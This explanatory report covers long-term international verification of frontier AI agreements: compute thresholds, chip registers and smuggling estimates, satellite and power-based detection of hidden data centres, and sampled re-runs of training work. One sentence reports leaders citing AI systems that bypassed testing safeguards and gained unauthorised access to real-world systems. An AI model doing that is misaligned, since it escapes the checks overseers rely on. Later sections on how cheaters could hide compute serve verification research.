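# Long-term international monitoring of advanced AI: institutions, verification and agreement

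## What would be monitored, and why over decades

International monitoring of advanced AI means that states, or a body acting for them, collect information about how other states and their companies build and use the most capable AI systems. Interest in it comes from fears that these systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and that people could lose control of the systems themselves. A state that fears either outcome may still be unwilling to hold back alone, since a rival that carries on could gain a strategic advantage. Monitoring is meant to let states that do not trust one another hold back together.

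Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which software feeds the model huge quantities of text, images or code and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the trained model for users, called inference, is a separate activity that can continue for years after training ends.

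Both activities use compute, meaning the calculations, counted in operations (FLOP), and the chips that perform them. AI chips are processors specialised for this work, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with large power supplies and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and notes that by early 2025 frontier projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes as its baseline an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's stock was 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

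Most proposals begin with compute because it depends on chips, which are physical objects that people can count. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good indicator, and algorithms are hard to track because they fit on a memory stick. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the rules apply, and exempt smaller projects.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

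Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares checking an arms control agreement to checking that a child has brushed its teeth. The toothbrushing example illustrates three basic terms. Monitoring is collecting information, such as feeling whether the toothbrush is wet. Verification is using that information to judge compliance, such as concluding from a dry brush that the child broke the rule. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as withholding dessert. Parents need no special tools because the evidence is plain. A state checking on a rival has incomplete evidence, some of it secret and some deliberately obscured, and Harack places AI close to this more difficult case.

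Different people can do the three jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, judges whether a state has complied but mostly leaves the response to other states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work, which checks that civilian material within a state stays in civilian use, from arms control, where states judge each other's conduct against an agreed limit. AI proposals tend to mix the two, which is partly understandable because private companies do much of the work that governments would be promising to restrain.

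Verification also needs a rule that somebody can check. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account of a September 2026 summit with the United States affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". No inspector could test that statement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how such goals might become concrete claims. An example would be "this data centre ran no training job above the threshold last year". Even if inspectors verified that claim perfectly, the rule may not achieve its purpose, because a model trained below the threshold can still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the choice of rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

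### What inspectors could watch

Chip production is the most concentrated part of the industry. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count new chips as they leave and see how fast the world's compute is growing. The counts would not show how the chips are later used, or include chips sold before the counting began. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest are spread across smaller firms and unknown owners.

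Data centres are easier to see than most things a state might wish to hide. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch identified sites holding 15% of the world's frontier chips in a search limited to large sites. Knowing a party's sites puts an upper limit on how much computing it could do, but falls far short of showing what it actually computes. Locations are also becoming somewhat less useful to know as developers get better at distributed training, which spreads one job over many sites. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings.

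Most proposed limits refer to the size of a training run, because bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, though the two are only loosely related. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not stop progress even if it were set below current levels, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. A record of the main training run also misses later improvements from further training or from letting the model compute for longer on each answer. A determined cheat could also divide a forbidden run among clusters of, say, 5,000 chips, none of which would stand out.

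Tests of finished models come closest to measuring what people care about, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. But the science of such tests is young. Evaluators today mostly get what Harack calls "black box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not see its training data or weights. They need some assurance that the model they tested is the one in use. They cannot test a model that nobody has told them about, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and rig the answers. Monitoring every running copy is even harder, because the weights are a file that can be copied. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-secured data centre and monitoring it closely.

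Research is the least tangible item. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers it because better methods can substitute for more chips. The paper notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, both of which help inspectors. Interviews and records of experiments might therefore expose a forbidden project well before its big training run. The paper also considers it likely that AI systems will take over much of this research. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview, and more of the evidence would be in the data centres where the automated researchers run.

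Incident reports can reveal failures that no existing rule covers. When 22 political leaders called for international oversight in September 2026, they cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). However, a report comes only after a failure, and only if somebody notices it and chooses to report it.

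### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

Almost all of this monitoring relies on parties reporting information about their own chips, sites and training runs. Such a report is called a declaration, and a data centre or factory listed in it is a declared site. Every declaration raises the questions of whether what the party declared is correct and whether it has declared everything.

The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from nuclear inspection. The IAEA had long offered assurance that states' declarations of nuclear material were correct. In the 1990s it set out to address completeness too, which led to a new model agreement in May 1997. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes the two tasks as verifying that no declared material has gone astray and that there is no undeclared material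 or activity. An inspector can do the first with a ledger and access to the listed sites, but the second requires looking in places where inspectors have not been invited.

Baker and colleagues carry the distinction over to AI and divide each half again. A declaration can be incorrect because it is false. It can also be accurate and still describe a breach, which the party hopes will go unnoticed. It can be incomplete because a declared data centre ran an unreported job, or because an entire data centre is missing from the list. If inspectors can rule out all four, it follows that every large-scale use of compute obeys the rules. (One gap remains, in that several small violations could add up to a large one; a safety margin in the thresholds would cover it.)

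Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a false log but a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. A party that wants to cheat without being caught will build the hidden site, so the regime's overall chance of catching it is roughly 30%, however good the log-checking becomes. Finding hidden sites therefore needs more effort than checking known ones, but Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found many measures for keeping known facilities within the rules and fewer for tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

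### From incident warnings to a full pause

Possible agreements differ greatly in how much of this they need. The table orders four of them by the access that outsiders would require.

| Agreement | What each party promises | What the others must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | To tell the others when something serious goes wrong | The messages; no site visits |
| Shared testing standards | To test models in an agreed way and share the results | The models, and evidence that the tested model is the one in use |
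| Limits on training | To declare large training runs, or to keep below a set size | Chip inventories and data-centre records, plus a search for undeclared sites |
| Full pause | To stop developing more capable systems | All of that, plus research and the people who do it |

The demands on monitoring increase most between the second row and the third. A party can prove that it tested a particular model by opening that model to scrutiny. But to prove that it did not carry out a large training run, it has to account for all the compute it owns and show that the account is complete. A pause requires still more monitoring. If, as Finke argues, data and algorithms can sustain progress under a compute cap, then stopping progress means monitoring research as well.

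The third row could take a mild form. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but may then go ahead. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. Each side would gain warning of what the other was doing. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, and thinks it plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader who did expect that would have little reason to sign.

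Giving inspectors more access can increase confidence in compliance, but it can also expose secrets. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also serve as cover for spying. The two sides settled on a treaty that did not ban underground tests. In AI, the secrets include model weights and training methods, which are themselves worth stealing. New techniques may reduce the trade-off by letting inspectors see the result of a check without the data behind it, but Harack doubts that existing commercial versions would withstand a serious attack by a major power.

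Whether rules on AI can be verified depends as much on what they cover as on how strict they are. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

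In late November 2026, no binding agreement in force provided for international inspection of frontier AI. The United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither included any means of verification. A French-led declaration on early warning was voluntary (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*), and the 22 leaders' appeal for a UN-linked institution created no agency. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September does not legally require any of them to change its conduct, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Some inspection happens within countries. British and American institutes test models under voluntary arrangements, and Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms (The Indian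 Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*). But Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, found no multilateral body with technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work. Even the older UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years and no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

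### Why decades are harder than a single check

A single inspection shows what a site was doing on one day. An agreement meant to last for decades has to keep providing this kind of information while almost everything it relies on changes.

Hardware and methods change fastest. Factories make more chips, each generation is faster, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a forbidden result. Koopmanschap and Barten ask which kind of monitoring would fail first as this happens. Inspecting known sites and tracking new chips remain fairly effective, because inspectors handle each chip individually. Searching for hidden capacity does not, because smaller facilities look more like other buildings and inspectors have more buildings to rule out. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty, so monitoring would probably be harder in practice.

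The same trend gives honest parties less time to react. A breakout is a party's attempt, secret or open, to gain a decisive lead by doing what the agreement forbids. The response window is the time the others have to act before that lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that have paused frontier development while compute continues to grow. The later a party secretly breaks the pause, the faster it catches up with the frozen frontier, and the shorter the window. In one worked example, cooperation remains supportable through month 18.9. That number depends on the inputs Gan chose, but the shrinking window is a bad sign for any pause that doesn't restrict chip production.

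Baker and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion through different reasoning. They think it is probably unviable to keep AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. Monitoring would instead focus on the newest systems, so that governments could understand them and prepare defences before those systems spread. Limits on chip manufacturing could give governments more time, but at considerable cost.

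A treaty's definitions can also become outdated. If it defines AI chips by today's products, the definition will eventually cover consumer electronics or fail to cover a new kind of processor. If it counts only the computation in the main training run, it would not capture a shift towards longer computation when models are used. Someone must have the authority to revise these definitions, and states that accepted the original treaty may not accept the revisions.

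Governments change too, and an inspectorate needs money every year from legislatures whose members may never have voted for the agreement. Finke expects states to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and therefore to want a way out. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far. This is deliberately short for an international agreement, because an outsider might catch up with a party that was bound for longer. The question of how to tell when the restrictions have served their purpose has received less attention. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which covers subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, sets out conditions under which it would lapse entirely.

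Inspectors do benefit from time in one respect, because verification methods can improve. Nuclear arms control had decades to refine its methods, while large-scale AI has drawn intense policy attention only since 2023. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the technical methods they survey need years of research, and that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often substitute for them in the meantime. New chips could include verification features that old ones lack, so a growing share of the world's compute would become easier to check as companies replaced their chips. It is unclear whether that gain would outpace the falling cost of a violation.

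## Finding chips and data centres that nobody has declared

Checks on declared data centres do not cover hidden ones, so several research groups have sketched a system for finding undeclared computing. No agency runs such a system, but most of its parts exist separately: customs offices record shipments of servers, satellite companies sell pictures of building sites, and reporters trace missing chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the job into catching AI chips on their way to an undeclared site and finding them after they arrive. The site might be an undeclared building or a concealed room inside a declared data centre.

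### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to record at the factory, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which a register would track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Parties would by default refuse to transfer chips anywhere else, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. A secret factory is not yet realistic, because plants that make frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

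The evidence gets weaker once the manufacturer has sold the chips. Distributors and cloud companies buy them inside servers and may sell them on. No international register exists, so the closest test of tracking these chips is the American effort, since October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia later counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's low case assumes that none did. The discrepancy came to light only because somebody compared the import records with a physical count, and a register would make such comparisons routine.

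Physical counts can fail too. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues, whom they accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly deceived auditors and falsified documents. An inspector therefore has to check that each device is the chip listed in the register, as well as count the devices.

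Customs records offer a check that needs no access to anyone's buildings, because the exporting and importing countries both log the same goods. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it can't prove smuggling because customs figures cover servers in general and do not identify the chips inside.

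A register records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is still there. In one design, servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can locate the chip precisely enough to show that it has left a region, but not to identify the building it is in. The check relies on a secret key stored in the chip to prove the chip's identity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development halted, warns in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and fake the location. If a chip stops replying, the check cannot show where it is, and inspectors have to go and look for it.

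### How many chips have gone missing

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips a tracking system might lose track of. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

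Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or chips that may never have arrived, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. The scaling matters most and is the least certain step. Epoch assumed that investigators have noticed about 25% of diversion, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000.

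The second method multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate is 700,000. Epoch then averages the two sets of simulated results, which narrows the interval. The resulting interval may be too narrow, because both calculations use some of the same cases and news reports.

Other estimates are broadly similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 flow at about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) drew on sources such as 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate and the market half of Epoch's model both built on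 the CNAS figure, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

Counts based only on documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. Open records are good for exposing particular routes, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

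It is debatable how far this applies to a treaty. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of chips that America restricts, so sellers can advertise, and reporters can count them. If China had agreed to a register, its police could pursue those sellers, but the remaining trade would be harder for outsiders to observe. A supporter of tracking could also point out that a 3% loss is small for a system with no register and no help from the country where the chips ended up, though whether it is small enough depends on how many chips someone would need to violate the treaty.

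### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of 10^26 operations or more. Assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% of this in practice because it spends time waiting for data. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Completing a run of 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 29,000 chips.

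Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, or one kilowatt each, so 29,000 would need about 29 MW. That is a lot of power for an industrial site, though little for an AI data centre. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The hidden cluster would have less than 3% of that capacity.

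A developer willing to wait longer needs fewer chips:

| Length of run | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 96 MW |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 200 days | 14,500 | 14 MW |
| 289 days | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 8 MW |

This takes the cheat longer, and a run that lasts a year gives employees more opportunity to talk and inspectors more opportunity to find the site. But the table may overstate the number of chips needed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that most frontier training now seems to use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. At the same 40% use, that would halve the chips and power in every row.

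The choice of threshold matters more than either. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Reaching the lowest threshold in 100 days takes 290 chips, and reaching the highest takes 290,000. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, they would be enough for two such runs at the highest threshold, more than twenty at 10^26, and over two thousand at the lowest.

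### What a site gives away

Satellites are the obvious tool for finding a data centre, because a state can use them without anyone's permission. Epoch's analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that its power use and the number of chips it could hold.

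The power estimates are fairly good once somebody has found the site. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where Epoch had one, and Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It tuned the model partly on those same comparison figures, so the model could do worse on an unfamiliar design. For instance, Epoch first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

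Finding the site in the first place is harder. Epoch usually begins with a news story, a permit or a company announcement, and only then looks at the images. As of 6 November 2026, it estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%, compared with 15% for the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The database may still miss more than half of the world's capacity, even though most owners have little reason to hide theirs. Epoch concentrates on the largest and newest sites, and acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

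The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, also considers satellite images well suited to following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. In one case, analysts already knew the location of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations.

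A program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images has produced more optimistic figures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They treat 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the size below which satellite detection may fail. But a program that recognises known data centres could still raise many false alarms when searching a whole country. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 of them.

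The limit is near 10 MW because of cooling. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large plant | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
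| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable unless someone disguises it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing feature |

Heat is useful because chips run day and night, so a working data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published one of a large data centre in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres and claimed that it revealed the site's activity in near real time. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and this illustrates a basic problem with thermal images, which can show that a building is full of busy computers but not what the computers are doing.

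Electricity records have the same problem, because other sites use power in similar ways. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also produce one, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which 137 have been identified in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. A data centre that draws 0.1 MW is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. A hostile government could also forbid utilities to share their records, and a site with its own power supply may not appear in them.

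Exhaust from on-site power generation can also be evidence of a data centre. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. It tracked the rise in emissions as the plant started up and found levels far higher than the plant's permit implied. However, the plant serves a load of nearly a gigawatt, more than 30 times that of the 29,000-chip cluster. The instrument covers the contiguous United States, and each measurement covers an area of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The study is therefore stronger evidence that satellites can measure emissions at known giant sites than that they can find small hidden ones.

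Intelligence agencies have other methods, but how well they work is secret. Intercepting network traffic is of limited use, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help with an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are useful for confirming an existing suspicion. Data centres also contain many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could expose a site that does not show up in satellite images.

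People who work at a hidden site, or who sold it equipment, may know who owns the chips and what they are for, which images cannot show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore lists whistleblowers among the ways to find undeclared data centres. MIRI suggests complementing whistleblowing with interviews arranged in advance, so that employees have a regular chance to speak. Smaller sites are still harder to find this way because they employ fewer people. The risks to whistleblowers also differ greatly between countries, and an international promise of protection does little for someone whose own government is running the project.

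### What *How to Catch a GPU* covers

Most of these size limits come from *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026. The paper groups the measures from eight proposals by three tasks that an agreement must accomplish: preventing chips in monitored facilities from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip into such a facility, and finding the chips outside these facilities. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a "breaking point", the size of violation below which the measures no longer work.

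Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include satellites and five include protection for whistleblowers. Two have no measure for finding hidden sites.

The paper's greater confidence in the first two tasks depends heavily on last resorts. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can have its power cut off, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can stop production. Both measures would work technically, but a government would have to agree to them or be forced to accept them, and the paper's technical analysis doesn't cover that. The paper also doesn't say how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

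The paper's technical scope is also narrow. It considers only specialised AI chips and does not settle whether enough consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could do the same work. Its figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on a single open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies might do better. Deliberate concealment could make detection harder, and the paper concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 29,000-chip cluster. Even so, the paper does not recommend putting most research into detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two tasks.

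### The chips that already exist

If a register covered every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search is the hardest part of the system because, while new chips can receive an identity at a handful of factories, inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of old ones from sales records, customs data and owners' statements. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the chips with no identified owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster, though the same chips could also form 34 clusters of 29,000.

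The total from which inspectors would subtract is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch removed about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of its estimated world stock, after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That correction was larger than Epoch's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' books should estimate the total more accurately than researchers working from public sources, but they would still depend on what later owners were willing to tell them.

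The longer a register of AI chips is delayed, the more unregistered chips there will be to find. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months would account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and postponing a register by a year would multiply the unregistered stock by 2.5. Once a register existed, the same growth would shrink the share of chips that predate it to only about 16% of the total after two years. Their number would not have fallen, however, and a party that wants to complete a forbidden run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's total. If the agreement also stopped chip production, the share would not fall either.

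## Checking what declared data centres compute

A register can show that a data centre holds 50,000 AI chips, but not what the chips are doing. To judge whether the site follows a rule such as "no training run above 10^26 operations", inspectors need evidence about the computation. The most direct evidence would be the training code, the data and the model weights, which an owner will not show to a rival. Most designs therefore use a machine that both sides trust to examine the secret material and give the inspectors only the result.

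### Counting, recording and re-running

Inspectors first visit the site, count the chips, and install cameras and seals so that nobody can move or swap a chip unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, because it requires access to buildings but no new technology. Ansari (2026), who rates the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also classes on-site inspection as ready to use. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose most thorough level adds short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, but the framework's designers do not yet consider that level feasible.

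Next, the owner records the work in a way it can't change later. During training, software saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals and calculates a hash of each one, a short string of characters that would change if even one number in the snapshot did. The owner gives the hashes to the inspectors and keeps the snapshots. The hashes don't reveal the weights, but if the inspectors later ask for the snapshot from 3 March, only the original will match the hash on file. The owner also gives the inspectors hashes of the code and data. Ansari traces this scheme to a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

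Once the hashes are on file, the inspectors choose stretches of the work at random. For each stretch, the owner loads the starting snapshot, the code and the data into a small cluster of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. The cluster repeats the work and compares its result with the next snapshot. It takes in a great deal of secret information but reports only "match" or "no match". No such cluster exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

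The comparison is difficult because, even without cheating, two runs of the same program can differ slightly. Chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors must either force the calculation into a fixed order or accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within the differences they accept. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an open problem.

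A match shows only that the record is true, so the cluster must also check whether the recorded work obeys the rule, for instance by adding up the operations or searching the data for forbidden material. Finally, the inspectors total the chip-hours they have confirmed. The site passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this step compute accounting.

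### How many samples are enough

Re-running everything would require a second data centre as large as the first. Sampling takes much less computing. If a share p of the work breaks the rule, n independent random samples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% of the work in breach, 100 samples give a 63% chance of catching it and 300 give 95%.

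The forbidden run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier needs about 29,000 chips for a hundred days. Suppose that an owner hides it inside a larger declared site, and that each sample covers one chip for a few minutes during the run.

| Chips at the site | Share doing forbidden work | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29% | 9 | 14 |
| 300,000 | 9.7% | 30 | 46 |
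| 1,100,000 | 2.6% | 113 | 173 |

These numbers are small, but they grow if the inspectors do not know when to look. At the largest site, if the samples are spread over a year, the forbidden share falls to 0.7% and a 95% chance of detection requires 414 samples. The formula also assumes that every re-run of forbidden work exposes it. If a re-run exposes it only half the time, the inspectors need about twice as many samples.

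A mismatch can't count as proof of cheating, because honest samples can also fail to match. If 1% of them failed because of rounding or a lost file, an honest owner facing 113 samples would have a 68% chance of at least one mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, and only later shutting down the cluster temporarily or imposing partial penalties.

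The most important assumption is that forbidden work can turn up in the sample. If inspectors draw from a list of declared jobs, they will never draw one the owner left off. It is better to pick a chip and a time, because the owner must then account for what that chip was doing. But the owner can claim the chip was idle, which leaves nothing to re-run. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence of how heavily the chips were used.

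### What a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, and a meter on the supply cable can measure energy without relying on the owner's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a meter would fail to exclude. The meter gives one total, which is the energy of the declared work, the hidden work and the overheads such as cooling. The inspectors do not know exactly how much energy the declared work should have used, and a cheat can hide other work inside that uncertainty. In simplified notation, the most that the energy budget allows is

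H = [(r_high − r_low) × D + U] / r_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each might plausibly use, U is the uncertainty about overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. A cheating operator runs the declared work as efficiently as possible, while the inspectors must allow for the inefficient case.

As an invented example, suppose the declared work takes up half of a site's capacity and each declared operation uses between 0.6 and 1.0 units of energy. Hidden operations can use as little as 0.4 units, and the overheads are known exactly. The hidden work could then reach 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.4, or half of the site's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the chips' free time, so the method uses the lower of the two limits.

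Kimpson and colleagues found that a site using Nvidia's A100 chips could hide computation equal to at most 1.16 times its declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. This upper bound assumes the cheat has every advantage at once, but a specific schedule designed to use as much energy as an honest run could still hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. Total power use is therefore weak evidence by itself. The upper bound falls to 0.059 under all the extra restrictions they consider, including the ability to re-run the declared work under known operating conditions.

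Whether 5.9% is low enough depends on the size of the site. For a data centre with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, the size of Colossus 2, it would allow about 5.6 × 10^26 hidden operations in a hundred days, enough for five forbidden runs. This assumes that a result from A100s applies to a whole site of newer chips, which nobody has tested. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. Both the meter and re-runs are necessary, because re-runs confirm the declared work and the meter limits what else the chips could have done.

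### Three designs and their opponents

The three main published designs combine these methods differently, but all assume that the cheater may be a government with an intelligence service and a large budget.

| Design | What it assumes about the opponent | How it checks declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | A well-resourced state, but enough political will to admit inspectors | Counting and cameras, compute accounting, re-runs, limits on data links |
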